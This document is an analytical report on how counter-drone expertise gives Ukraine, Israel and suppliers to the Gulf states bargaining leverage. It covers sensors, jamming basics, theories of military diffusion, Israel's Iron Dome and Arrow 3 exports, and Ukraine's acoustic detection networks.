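# Counter-drone expertise, bargaining power and arms control: Ukraine, Israel and the Gulf states

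## What counter-drone expertise is and how it can become bargaining power

Counter-drone expertise is the ability to find and stop hostile drones at a price the defender can keep paying. Air defence crews have shot at drones for decades, but the skill became scarce and sought after only in the 2020s, when Russia and Iran began to launch thousands of one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode on it. The main example is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds under the name Geran. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) puts its price between $20,000 and $50,000 and its range at up to 2,000 kilometres. An interceptor missile for the Patriot, an American air defence system, costs about $4 million.

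No country has more practice against the Shahed than Ukraine. The Cipher Brief, a US security news outlet, reports that Russia has launched nearly 57,000 drones of this type at Ukrainian cities in four years of war, and that Ukraine now stops close to 90 percent of them. When Iran used the same weapon against the Gulf states in early 2026, the United States asked Kyiv for help. Ukraine was short of money and missiles, but it had expertise that much richer states wanted. What a supplier can get in return for such expertise depends partly on the expertise itself, which is more a chain of tasks than a single device, and partly on whether the buyer can get it elsewhere.

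### Detect, track, identify, defeat

Stopping a drone requires detecting, tracking, identifying and defeating it, though armed forces divide the work in various ways. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026) praises a primer from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a US counter-drone body. The primer lists detect, deny, disrupt, defeat and discipline, to move readers away from the assumption that countering drones means shooting them down.

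Drones are harder to detect than crewed aircraft because they are small and slow and fly low. *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a Royal United Services Institute study (Watling and Bronk, 2024), explains that if crews set conventional radar to register slow objects with faint reflections, the display fills with false alarms. Defenders therefore combine sensors. Purpose-built radar gives a precise position, but it has to transmit, and hostile receivers can usually detect it from one and a half times its own detection range. Microphones transmit nothing and are inexpensive, though a single one gives only a direction. Radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, and cameras can show the drone itself unless fog, rain or dust obscures it. Machine learning helps to separate the sound of an engine, or a small spot of contrast in an image, from the background.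 Watling and Bronk consider the sound processing straightforward, but say that a library of drone sounds and an algorithm that can tell them apart are hard to obtain, and call these "valuable intellectual property".

Tracking means following the object from moment to moment to predict its course and speed. Cheap sensors rarely do this well enough to aim a weapon. A track from microphones, for example, is usually two-dimensional and arrives too late. But cheap sensors can still pass a bearing to a better instrument, such as a camera with a laser rangefinder or a fire-control radar, which then has to search only a small patch of sky. This handover is called cueing. Software can also merge reports from many sensors into one track and reduce the data the network has to carry.

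Identification means working out what a drone is doing and whose it is. A crewed aircraft's type indicates much of its mission, but two drones of the same shape may carry quite different equipment. Watling and Bronk recommend comparing radio emissions, flight profile, silhouette and sound. A drone that hovers and transmits constantly is probably observing, while one that flies fast on a steady course and transmits little is probably a one-way attack drone. Algorithms can build libraries of such profiles.

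Identifying whose equipment has been detected causes more trouble. At a US exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk watched a counter-drone system classify friendly troops' personal radios as drones and knock out a squadron's communications. Two months earlier, American air defenders in Jordan had mistaken an attacking drone for one of their own returning, and three US soldiers died. Agostino Manfre of DroneShield, a maker of counter-drone systems, argues in Inside Unmanned Systems' *C-UAS* that AI classification is now part of the core decision rather than an extra. DroneShield has an interest in that view, but the two errors show why armies might share it.

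A defender can defeat a drone without destroying it by using electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt or deceive an opponent's navigation, communications or sensors. Its methods include jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. Otherwise the defender has to hit the drone with gunfire, a laser, an interceptor missile or an interceptor drone, a small, cheap drone that destroys another in the air by collision or explosion. AI can match weapons to targets and provide terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon onto its target in the last part of the flight without a pilot's commands.

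The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. At the prices Horowitz and Kahn give, firing one Patriot missile at a $35,000 Shahed gives a ratio of about 114. The Coyote, a cheaper American counter-drone weapon at $125,000 a shot, gives about 3.6. Interceptor drones attract buyers because they can bring the ratio below one.

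### What is left for a person to do

Software can run much of this chain while a person still decides whether to attack. In the most manual arrangement, a pilot watches the video from an interceptor drone and steers it into the target. In other systems, a person only approves the attack. Smart Shooter's SMASH rifle sight follows a drone, calculates the aim and times the shot for when the weapon lines up, but, according to an announcement in Soldier Systems Daily, the operator still decides whether to engage. More automated systems choose a target and attack unless a person stops them in time. With some weapons, nobody intervenes once they are active.

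That last arrangement, in which nobody can intervene, is possible even with simple technology. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, distinguishes automatic systems, which respond mechanically to a stimulus, from automated ones, which follow pre-programmed steps, and autonomous ones, which pursue a goal within set limits. An explosive on a tripwire is automatic, yet it leaves nobody to intervene, while a sophisticated tracker may wait for human approval. The level of human control can also change during a single interception, as when a pilot steers for minutes before terminal guidance takes over for the final seconds. Approval means less when time is short, because an operator with dozens of targets and a few seconds for each has little more control than one who can only abort. States still disagree about where on this scale an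 "autonomous weapon system" begins.

### Equipment, software, data and people

A supplier of counter-drone expertise can sell four goods, some of which take longer to transfer than others. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) attributes the effect of Iran's attacks to production capacity, doctrine, targeting and integration with other weapons as much as to the drones. Defence against drones likewise depends on these factors as much as on the equipment.

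Production and shipping limit how quickly equipment can be delivered, and the best equipment is slow to arrive. Lockheed produced about 600 Patriot interceptor missiles in 2025, according to Horowitz and Kahn, and hopes to reach 2,000 by 2027. Sensors and interceptor drones assembled from commercial parts face fewer such limits.

Software costs a lot to create but little to copy. Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that training an algorithm takes a great deal of computing power, while running the finished product takes far less. A supplier can hand it over in an afternoon. But the software is suited to the drones in use when it was trained, so it needs revising when the attacker changes the airframe, the engine or the navigation.

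Combat data means recorded engine sounds, radar tracks, radio signatures and the results of attempted interceptions. Test ranges can supply some of it, but only combat supplies real data in quantity. Watling and Bronk describe acoustic libraries as hard to obtain, but elsewhere expect NATO members to have "little difficulty" in getting signature data, since Ukraine already has most of it. Both can be true, because the data exists but access depends on the goodwill of whoever holds it, and the holder can ask for something in return.

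Trained people and their routines are the slowest to transfer. A crew has to learn which alarms to ignore, and its commanders have to keep jammers from disrupting friendly radios and guns from firing on friendly drones. Watling and Bronk want armies to practise jamming and live fire together, with all their other communications running, or to use a simulator where training-area rules forbid this. The squadron that lost its radios had working equipment but no routine that required someone to check.

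### Two accounts of how military innovations spread

How long a supplier stays ahead depends on how fast others can acquire these goods, and political scientists have two main accounts of that speed. One is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that the spread of an innovation depends on the money and organisational change it requires. The financial requirement depends mostly on the cost per unit and is lower where civilian industry makes similar things. The organisational change involves recruitment, training, doctrine and the careers that lead to high rank. Horowitz expects militaries to cope better with change if they define their task broadly, spend on experiments and are young organisations.

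Horowitz's favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, because it was the best in the world at battleships, used it to carry spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. In Horowitz's scheme, carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, nuclear weapons require much money but little reorganisation, and suicide bombing requires little money but much reorganisation. Horowitz predicts that expensive innovations entrench states that are already strong, while cheap ones threaten them. He also predicts that the more reorganisation an innovation requires, the longer the first user's lead should last.

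An interceptor drone costs little and draws on commercial technology, so the theory implies that many states will soon own some. Organising a force to use them looks harder. An air defence force built around a few missile batteries would have to raise many small crews, connect them to a dense network of sensors and let them share airspace with its own aircraft. Horowitz's 2018 article describes the US Air Force, dominated by fighter pilots, as relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. The theory therefore predicts that states will buy interceptors quickly but take longer to master them, and that old and successful forces will take the longest. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz makes a similar argument about AI in general, expecting its many civilian uses to limit the advantage of moving first but adding that effective military use may require a good deal of organisational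 change.

The theory's weaker half is the organisational one. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* argues that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital, which invites circular reasoning because the fact that a military adopted something becomes the evidence that it had the capacity to do so. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, objected to using an organisation's age to measure its flexibility. Writing about terrorist groups, they proposed size instead. The Yale reviewer also thinks the theory neglects demand. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies because its rulers badly wanted them.

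Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, despite globalisation and computer espionage. Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, whereas China, with far better access to foreign technology, was still struggling to match American stealth fighters when they wrote. Much of the explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully pass on in documents or equipment. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors on this point: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." In an interview with the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady, published as *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli gave examples of small errors that can ruin a modern weapon,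 such as impurities in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of the wrong diameter. China had worked on one class of jet engine since the 1980s, and its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

Little of this applies to the airframe of a cheap interceptor drone. In a paper for the NATO Defense College, Gilli and Gilli say that imitation has become harder especially for ships and aircraft meant for contested environments, and a small drone with a commercial motor has few of the hidden tolerances of a jet engine. American engineers have already copied an attack drone, the Shahed-136, and the Pentagon pushed the result, called LUCAS, through its purchasing system in eighteen months. Tacit knowledge might still protect the combination of sensors, software and crews from imitation, along with the judgement of people who have done the work under fire. Andrea Gilli adds that such experience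 perishes quickly when people stop using it. A supplier at war keeps its skill fresh by fighting, but a buyer that trains its crews once and then lets them disperse will lose most of what it paid for.

The Gillis' record on drones is mixed. In 2019 Mauro Gilli dismissed the earlier alarm about drone proliferation as "surreal", arguing that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, hard to make reliable and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Seven years later Iran was firing one-way attack drones by the thousand. The earlier debate was mostly about large, remotely piloted aircraft for surveillance and strikes on militants, and defenders did shoot down most of Iran's drones. But Gilli's argument did not allow for weapons that, at $35,000 each, can succeed even when most of them fail.

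Both accounts imply that interceptor drones will spread fast and competence in using them slowly, but they explain the delay differently. Horowitz attributes it to the adopting organisation, which a determined reform could change. The Gillis argue that the knowledge itself takes years of practice to acquire, even when a military is willing to learn. If a rich and fairly young military reorganised at once and still struggled, that would support the Gillis' explanation.

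The years before 2026 do not settle whether Ukraine's low-cost defences are hard to copy. The Cipher Brief reports that neither the Gulf states nor US forces in the region copied them before Iran attacked, though they had the money and four years to watch. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, Ruzic (2026) attributes the American gap in military AI to institutions, not technology, which is consistent with Horowitz's argument. But if these militaries never tried to copy the defences, not having them does not show that copying is hard. The simpler explanation may be the Yale reviewer's, that there was no demand.

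### Leverage and outside options

A state has leverage over another when it can get a concession because the other would lose more if cooperation ended. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument about trade in 1945. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) summarises his view that commerce can create dependence, influence and even domination, because every government controls its borders and can interrupt trade or threaten to. A partner that can get an equally good deal elsewhere has little reason to fear an interruption. What a party can get if a particular deal fails is its outside option, and most of the leverage discussed below depends on which side has the better one.

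Suppose drones will do $100 million of damage a month to a Gulf buyer. Supplier A can send equipment and a team that prevent $80 million of that damage, at a cost to A of $20 million. The deal creates a gain of $60 million. If neither side has an alternative and they split the gain equally, the buyer pays A $50 million and each side comes out $30 million ahead.

Now Supplier B appears. B's package is worse: it prevents only 60 of the damage, but B charges 20 for it, so the buyer can walk away from A and still be 40 ahead. Of the 60 that a deal with A creates, the buyer can get 40 without A. Only the remaining 20 is left to divide. Each side takes 10 of it, and A's price drops from 50 to 30:

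price = A's cost + half of (total gain − buyer's outside option) = 20 + ½ (60 − 40) = 30

A's gain has fallen from 30 to 10, or from half of the total to a sixth, even though its package stops as many drones as before and the buyer never signs a deal with B. If B improved enough for the buyer to gain 60 without A, A would have no bargaining power left.

The equal split is a convention, and the size of the fall depends on it. Under another standard rule, an outside option matters only if it beats what the buyer would get anyway. The buyer would then hold out for 40 and no more, and A would get a price of 40. A does worse under either rule, but under the second, a weak competitor that left the buyer less than 30 ahead would have no effect.

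The price also depends on A's needs. Suppose there is no B, but a collapse of the talks would cost A 20 because A needs the buyer's money for its own air defence. With an equal split, A now settles for 40 instead of 50. A supplier at war may therefore have the best product but be the least able to hold out for a higher price. Before any attack, a buyer may expect only 10 a month in damage. A package that prevents 8 of that is worth less to the buyer than the 20 it costs to provide, so no price will suit both sides. That would be enough to explain why the Gulf states did not copy Ukraine's methods earlier, even if there was no failure of organisation or know-how.

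The example treats expertise as one thing that A can supply or withhold, but the four goods differ in how much A can withhold after delivery. A supplier can withhold spare parts, but it can't take back the equipment it has delivered or the skills it has taught. Hirschman's threat of interruption works best on things the buyer needs continually, such as fresh combat data, software updates and instructors whom their government can call home. Tacit knowledge keeps a buyer dependent for longer, but it also makes the product slow to deliver and hard to value before the next attack.

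### Three tests for the cases

It is easy to claim after a friendly summit that a supplier gained influence through its expertise, so each case needs the same three questions. The first is what the supplier asked for. Public requests are an imperfect guide because governments exaggerate some and keep others private, but it is hard to identify a concession without a request.

Missiles, money or a changed vote that the supplier has already received are stronger evidence of bargaining power than a promise of any of them. A framework agreement, such as the ten-year Drone Deals that Ukraine has signed, counts as evidence to the extent that the supplier has received such things under it.

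The hardest question is what would probably have happened without the expertise, which is the outside option applied to history. In the invented bargain, A received 50. If the buyer would have given A 35 anyway, as aid to a friendly country at war, the expertise accounts for 15. Nobody can observe that 35 directly, so the usable evidence is what comparable states without such skills got from the same partner, and whether the terms changed when another supplier appeared.

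## Israel's air defence exports and their political use, 2011 to 2025

Israel began to turn its experience of bombardment into exports about a decade before Ukraine did. Its best-known product, Iron Dome, shoots down short-range rockets, mortar shells and drones. The state-owned company Rafael started work on it in December 2007 and had a battery in the field a little over three years later. On 7 April 2011 the battery's radar detected a rocket from Gaza. The software predicted that it would land in Ashkelon, a city of more than 130,000 people, and the crew had seconds to decide whether to fire, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Iron Dome's current capabilities are light years beyond its original design* (2021). The crew fired, and Iron Dome destroyed a rocket in combat for the first time.

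### How Iron Dome chooses its targets

An unguided rocket burns its fuel in the first moments of flight and then coasts, so a computer can work out where it will land. Iron Dome's software compares that point with a map of the areas the battery has to protect and ignores rockets that will miss them. For each of the others, it calculates more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, allowing for no-fire zones and friendly aircraft, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. It then proposes one for the operator to approve. The operator can instead pick another from the list or assign a particular launcher by hand. The Tamir missile flies to the planned meeting point, finds the target with its own sensor and explodes beside it.

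Software therefore does the tracking, sorting and aiming, while the crew has only seconds to decide whether to fire. Several of Israel's air defence systems can often reach the same missile, and All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* reports that the choice between them is now largely automatic, under a policy the air force sets in advance.

Iron Dome stays affordable because it does not fire at harmless rockets. In May 2021 militants in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets. By one count in CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, about 1,500 approached populated areas and Iron Dome stopped 1,428 of them. A Tamir interceptor costs tens of thousands of dollars, so not firing at the rest saved at least tens of millions. The often-quoted success rate of 90 percent covers only the rockets that Iron Dome engaged, according to Janes' *Iron Dome sustains interception rate*.

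The method works less well against drones. A one-way attack drone flies under power and can turn, so the defender cannot tell from its present course where it will hit and has to treat nearly every one as a threat. Iron Dome shot down its first five drones in the same fighting in 2021. But a Tamir interceptor costs about as much as a Shahed drone, and the defender can save few interceptors by letting drones through.

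### American money and American permission

Rafael developed Iron Dome without American funds or technology, and Israel can normally export such a weapon without asking Washington. In 2011, however, the United States began to pay for batteries and missiles. By 2025 it had given more than $6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel*. In return, Israel promised in an exchange of letters not to export the system without US consent. As a result, Iron Dome still had no foreign customer in 2016 despite worldwide interest, according to Defense News' *Still No Sales for Israel's Iron Dome* (2016). Israel could sell the system's radar freely, and had sold it to India, Canada and others.

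A 2014 co-production agreement tied the United States and Israel more closely by giving the US Missile Defense Agency full access to Iron Dome's technology and American factories a share of the work, which stood at 30 percent in 2023. Neither government can transfer the system to a third country without the other's consent, according to The National Interest's *Why Israel's Iron Dome Missile Defense Isn't Fighting for Ukraine*. Singapore has reportedly bought Iron Dome since then, and The Jerusalem Post expects Romania to follow.

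Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu now wants to phase out American military aid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026), this is unlikely to make Israel independent soon, because its missile defences rely on American help.

The sale of Arrow 3 to Germany shows how Washington's consent works. Arrow 3 destroys ballistic missiles above the atmosphere and is no use against Shahed drones. Israel and the United States had developed it together since 2008, with about $1.5 billion from Congress, so the State Department had to approve any export. German interest became public in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. For a time Washington neither approved nor refused the sale. JNS's *Political factors delaying Israel's sale of Arrow 3 to Germany* attributes the delay partly to worry about setting a precedent for exporting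 systems partly funded by American taxpayers.

The United States approved Israel's sale of Arrow 3 to Germany on 17 August 2023. The director general of Israel's Ministry of Defense said in the ministry's *Arrow 3* that the parts American factories made for Israel's system would "also be produced for Germany", so the sale brought work to the United States too. Germany immediately committed $600 million towards the price, which the ministry put at $3.5 billion. Genovese (2025) puts the price of three batteries at €4 billion ($4.6 billion) in *Israel Delivers the First ARROW 3 Battery to Germany*. Israel handed over the first battery on 3 December 2025. Two weeks later the German parliament approved another $3.1 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Expanded $6.5B Arrow agreement with Germany now largest Israeli defense export deal* (2025).

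Israel publicly sought money and production capacity from the deal with Germany, and it got both. Israel's defence ministry expects the contract to speed up the manufacture of Arrow missiles for the country's own forces. There is much less evidence that Berlin made a political concession in return. Washington had the clearest leverage, because it could delay the largest defence export in Israel's history by not answering the request for approval.

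### Who bought, and how much

The defence ministry publishes the value of contracts signed each year, as companies report them. The table combines the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) with the ministry's announcements: *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023), *For the Third Consecutive Year, Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2024), *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025) and *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). Most dollar values for the two narrower categories are calculated from the ministry's percentages.

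| Year | All defence exports | Missiles, rockets and air defence | Abraham Accords states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12.5bn | $2.4bn (19%) | $3.0bn (24%) |
| 2023 | $13.1bn | $4.7bn (36%) | $0.4bn (3%) |
| 2024 | $14.8bn | $7.1bn (48%) | $1.8bn (12%) |
| 2025 | $19.2bn | $5.6bn (29%) | $2.9bn (15%) |

Exports slightly more than tripled, from $5.8 billion in 2015 to $19.2 billion in 2025, according to the ministry's own figures, although the ministry says they quadrupled in a decade.

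The last column covers the Arab states that established relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords of 2020, chiefly the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco. For 2025 the ministry relabelled the category "MENA" (Middle East and North Africa), so that year's figure may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. Lappin and Binnie's *Israel announces surge in defence exports to Arab countries* reported that sales to these states more than tripled in 2022, from $853 million the year before. The Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, attacked the Emirates in 2022, and Israel reportedly responded with two air defence systems, SPYDER and Barak, according to RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties*. Sales fell to $0.4 billion in 2023, which suggests that a few large contracts explain most of the 2022 increase.

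The Emirates recognised Israel before buying its air defences, so recognition cannot have been a simple result of the sales. The sales probably deepened the relationship, which by 2026 was close enough for Israel to send an Iron Dome battery and its crew to the Emirates. Saudi Arabia, which also faces Iranian missiles, still ties recognition of Israel to progress towards a Palestinian state. Israel's air defences have strengthened ties with Arab governments that had already recognised it, but have not yet persuaded another to do so.

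### Refusing Ukraine

Israel also used its air defences politically by withholding them. In the spring of 2021, Ukraine asked the United States for Iron Dome. According to Mosaic's *Israel Reportedly Halted Sale of Iron Dome Technology to Ukraine* (2022), Israeli officials let Washington know that they would not agree, because they feared damaging relations with Russia, which had great influence in Syria. Israel continued to refuse Kyiv's repeated requests after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

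Israeli officials and commentators gave several reasons for not giving Ukraine Iron Dome. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel did not want to endanger its arrangement with Moscow, under which Russian forces did not interfere with Israeli air strikes on Iranian targets in Syria. According to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu rules out giving Ukraine Iron Dome anti-missile system*, Netanyahu said in June 2023 that Iran might obtain the system, copy it and use it against Israel. Some also argued that Iron Dome could not stop the long-range missiles hitting Ukrainian cities.

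The argument about range is the weakest, since Ukraine wanted the system for use against Iranian drones, which the system can shoot down. Netanyahu's worry was reasonable once Iran and Russia were trading weapons, and sending Israeli crews, as Israel did in the Emirates, would have put Israeli soldiers into a war with Russia. But Israel had already refused in 2021, before Russia was firing Shaheds at Ukraine, so its relations with Moscow were probably the main reason from the start.

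The refusal also covered equipment that Israel did not own. The US Army had bought two Iron Dome batteries for $373 million, and in May 2023 a general told the Senate that one was ready to deploy. The next month, US senators Van Hollen and Graham (2023) complained that Israel had "blocked the United States from transferring these batteries". US funding had given Washington a say over Israeli exports, but the partnership also let Israel stop the US Army from giving away batteries it had bought.

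Israel faced only modest consequences for withholding air defence weapons from Ukraine. The policy drew criticism in the West and annoyed some US senators, including Lindsey Graham, but Congress still voted an extra $5.2 billion for Israeli missile defence in the 2024 fiscal year, after the Gaza war had begun. Israel did allow exports of systems that warn of missile and drone attacks, and in January 2025 the United States sent Ukraine 90 Patriot missiles from Israel, which had retired its Patriot batteries.

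Kyiv turned to Western donors for Patriot and the older HAWK system, and at home it turned to microphones, jammers and eventually interceptor drones. It would have needed these even if Israel had agreed to its request. An Iron Dome battery protects about 150 square kilometres, according to the senators' letter, and Ukraine covers some 600,000. Bob argued at the time, in *Would Israel be impacted by US selling Iron Dome to Ukraine?*, that a single battery would make little difference. Israel's refusal may hurt it commercially in the longer term, because Ukraine went on to offer the Gulf states a cheaper defence against the same drones.

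### The drones that got through

Israel's enemies fired 27,000 to 34,000 rockets, missiles and drones at it between October 2023 and January 2025, according to estimates collected by the Congressional Research Service. Israeli systems worked well against most of the rockets and missiles. Drones caused more trouble relative to their number. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, inflicted casualties in northern Israel with fast, low-flying drones. After repeated failures, the Houthis changed their drones' approach routes into southern Israel and began to get through. In July 2024 one of their drones killed a person in Tel Aviv.

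Iran's large drone and missile attack of April 2024 killed no Israelis, but a former Israeli general estimated that Israel, the United States and their partners spent about $1.1 billion to stop it. A rich state with American support can afford that once or twice, but it could hardly afford to do so every week.

Israel has kept revising its defences. In Ynet's 2026 article *Vigilant to threat from Iran*, an Iron Dome battery commander said the current versions differed from those used in the June 2025 war with Iran. Drones remain a problem, and in November 2026 the Israel Ministry of Defense announced a joint trial with the United States of 20 counter-drone systems.

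Israel's main hope for bringing down the cost is Iron Beam, a ground-based laser that Rafael announced in 2014 and Israel demonstrated in 2022. It can destroy a rocket, mortar shell or drone up to 2.7 miles (about 4.3 km) away by tracking it and heating it with two high-energy beams. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of each use at two to four dollars, so the cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 drone is close to zero, excluding the price of the laser itself. Israel intends the laser to complement missiles because its range is short, bad weather weakens the beam, and a swarm would require several batteries. In May 2025 Israel had not yet deployed it but planned to do so that year, so by the end of 2025 it had been in regular service for a few months at most. A version went to the Emirates during the 2026 war.

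### What "combat-proven" is worth

Each year Israel's defence ministry credits the rise in exports partly to success in battle. At IDEX 2025, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, Israel's foreign ministry advertised "combat-proven drone defense systems". Success in battle plausibly helps sales, since a buyer cannot easily test an air defence system against a real attack and may trust a supplier that has survived one. However, some cases do not fit this explanation well.

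Iron Dome sold nothing abroad for at least five years, despite having the most famous combat record of any system of its kind, because Israel had given Washington a veto over exports. Germany chose Arrow 3 before the war that established the system's reputation. Germany's second order came after that war, so performance may have helped, but the chief executive of Israel Aerospace Industries, the manufacturer, also stressed that the company had delivered the first battery on time.

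Germany accounts for much of the growth in air defence sales. Without its $3.1 billion Arrow expansion, sales of missiles, rockets and air defence in 2025 were about $2.5 billion, roughly the same as in 2022. The Times of Israel's *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row* attributes Europe's spike in 2024 to the original Arrow sale, which it values at $4.6 billion. Without that sale, the 2024 figure is also about $2.5 billion. Only 2023 stands out, and the Gaza war did not begin until October of that year. About three quarters of the growth in total exports between 2024 and 2025 came from cameras and other observation equipment, which rose from 6 to 22 percent of sales. These figures do not suggest that two years of highly visible interceptions attracted many new air defence customers.

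Other explanations fit at least as well. CTech attributes European purchases largely to the rise in defence spending after Russia's invasion, and the head of the ministry's export directorate also cites bigger foreign budgets. The ministry also eased its licensing rules and negotiated more sales directly between governments, which grew from $412 million in 2018 to about $10 billion in 2025. The role of price is harder to judge, because the ministry publishes the contracts Israel won but not the bids it lost. American funding may help keep prices down, since Israel does not have to recover from customers what Congress has already paid.

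A combat record probably helps most with buyers that already have the money and whose purchases the United States will permit. Even these buyers want more than the finished weapon. Globes' *Israel's defense exports hit new record* links the growth in government deals to demands that Israel transfer know-how and production lines, often up to about 30 percent of the transaction. Customers that make part of a system at home will depend less on Israel for the next one.

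## How Ukraine learned to find and jam drones, 2022 to 2025

By 13 September 2022 Russia was using Iranian Shahed drones near Kupiansk, in north-eastern Ukraine. On 10 October it launched 24 of them, along with 84 missiles, at the country's energy system. Ukraine had few suitable weapons against them. It had about 250 launchers for the Soviet S-300 air defence system and 72 for the shorter-range Buk, according to Terzi and Khomovska's (2026) history of the air campaign for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group. But Russian factories made the missiles for both systems, so Ukraine had to rely on its old stocks and what other countries had left. Western systems arrived a few at a time, and each missile fired at a drone left one fewer to use against cruise missiles.

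Ukraine improvised with mobile fire groups, teams of four to eight people who drove out during an air-raid alert with a heavy machine gun, a light anti-aircraft gun or a shoulder-fired missile. Many members were volunteers with ordinary jobs. They hunted mostly at night, often by ear, and their guns could not reach much above 1.5 kilometres. A group was therefore useful only if it was already waiting near the drone's route, so someone had to work out the route first.

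### Listening for engines

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low aircraft. By a standard formula, the greatest distance in kilometres at which radar can detect an aircraft is about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √aircraft height), with both heights in metres. For an antenna 10 metres up, an airliner at 10,000 metres comes over the horizon about 425 kilometres away. A drone at 60 metres, the low end of the range that Terzi and Khomovska give for early Shahed flights, appears only 45 kilometres away, less than 15 minutes before it arrives. Hills, trees and buildings shorten the warning further. Soviet engineers had also built the S-300 and Buk radars to find faster, higher and larger targets. Russia targeted the radars too, so crews often had to move them or switch them off.

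A Shahed's engine makes a loud, low buzz, and two Ukrainian networks, Zvook and Sky Fortress, spread microphones across the country to listen for it. A sensor with several microphones can estimate the direction of the sound from small differences in when it reaches each one. The network locates the drone where the bearings from two or more sensors cross, and a series of these positions gives its route. Zvook's developers were aiming for an accuracy of about five degrees with a four-microphone sensor, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. A five-degree error at five kilometres puts the estimate off by about 440 metres, which is still close enough to send a gun crew to the right road.

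Sky Fortress had 9,500 sensors by July 2024, according to General James Hecker, the commander of US Air Forces in Europe, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ukraine Achieving Low-Cost Kills Against Russia's Attack Drones*. SOFX's *Ukraine’s Innovative Sky Fortress System Successfully Counters Russian Drones* puts the price at $400 to $500 per sensor, or at most $4.75 million for all 9,500, not much more than one Patriot missile. Terzi and Khomovska report more than 14,000 sensors in 2025, at $400 to $1,000 each. A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* said covering the whole country below 1,000 metres cost under €50 million, a figure that may include communications and software, or more than one network. All of these figures are very low for monitoring a large country. NATO has since agreed to pay for another 15,000 sensors,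 according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*.

The network sends its tracks to tablets that the gun crews carry. SOFX reports that people can use the tablets after a few hours' training, and that Ukraine stopped 80 of 84 drones in one attack. That is weak evidence for the network, because nobody knows how many of the 80 the crews would have found without it. Ukraine also enlisted civilians through ePPO, an app that engineers in Odesa released in the spring of 2022. Anyone who sees or hears a drone or missile can report it by pressing a button. The developers told Terzi and Khomovska that their software turns a cluster of reports into a position and a direction in two to four seconds, and that the app had more than 850,000 users by late 2025.

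### One map for many feeds

Each detection still has to reach a crew that can act on it. Ukraine's best-known tool for this is Delta, software that puts drone video, satellite images, reports from ground sensors and other information on a shared map. CEPA's *The Heart of War* compares it with the operations rooms of the Battle of Britain, where staff combined reports from radar stations, observers and gun batteries by hand. Delta grew from a single application for troops in the field. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* contrasts this with the Pentagon, which has struggled for decades to connect the US armed services through a top-down plan.

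In UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*, the Ukrainian government announced that Delta was in use at every level of the armed forces by October 2025. The US Army Secretary, Daniel Driscoll, called it "absolutely incredible" and better than comparable American systems, according to DroneXL, a drone news site. Driscoll had reason to defend the American systems, so his praise is more credible than a seller's.

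Ukraine's forces had good software for sharing a map well before they developed good habits for using it. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026), the Air Force's deputy commander, Pavlo Yelizarov, admitted that until recently individual units had chosen their own radar positions, and regional commands had been content if a drone flew on and hit another region.

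### How jamming and spoofing work

A Shahed steers by satellite navigation. Its receiver compares the arrival times of signals from several satellites and works out its position from them. These signals are very weak when they arrive, because a transmitter's power spreads over an ever larger sphere. If a transmitter of power P radiates equally in all directions, the strength S at distance d is

S = P / (4πd²)

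A ground transmitter 20 kilometres from a drone is 1,000 times nearer than a satellite 20,000 kilometres away, so at equal power its signal is 1,000², or a million, times stronger when it reaches the drone. Even a modest ground transmitter has a large advantage, but the real advantage is smaller than this calculation suggests because satellites concentrate their power towards the Earth, receivers can pick a known code out of a good deal of noise, and hills block ground transmitters.

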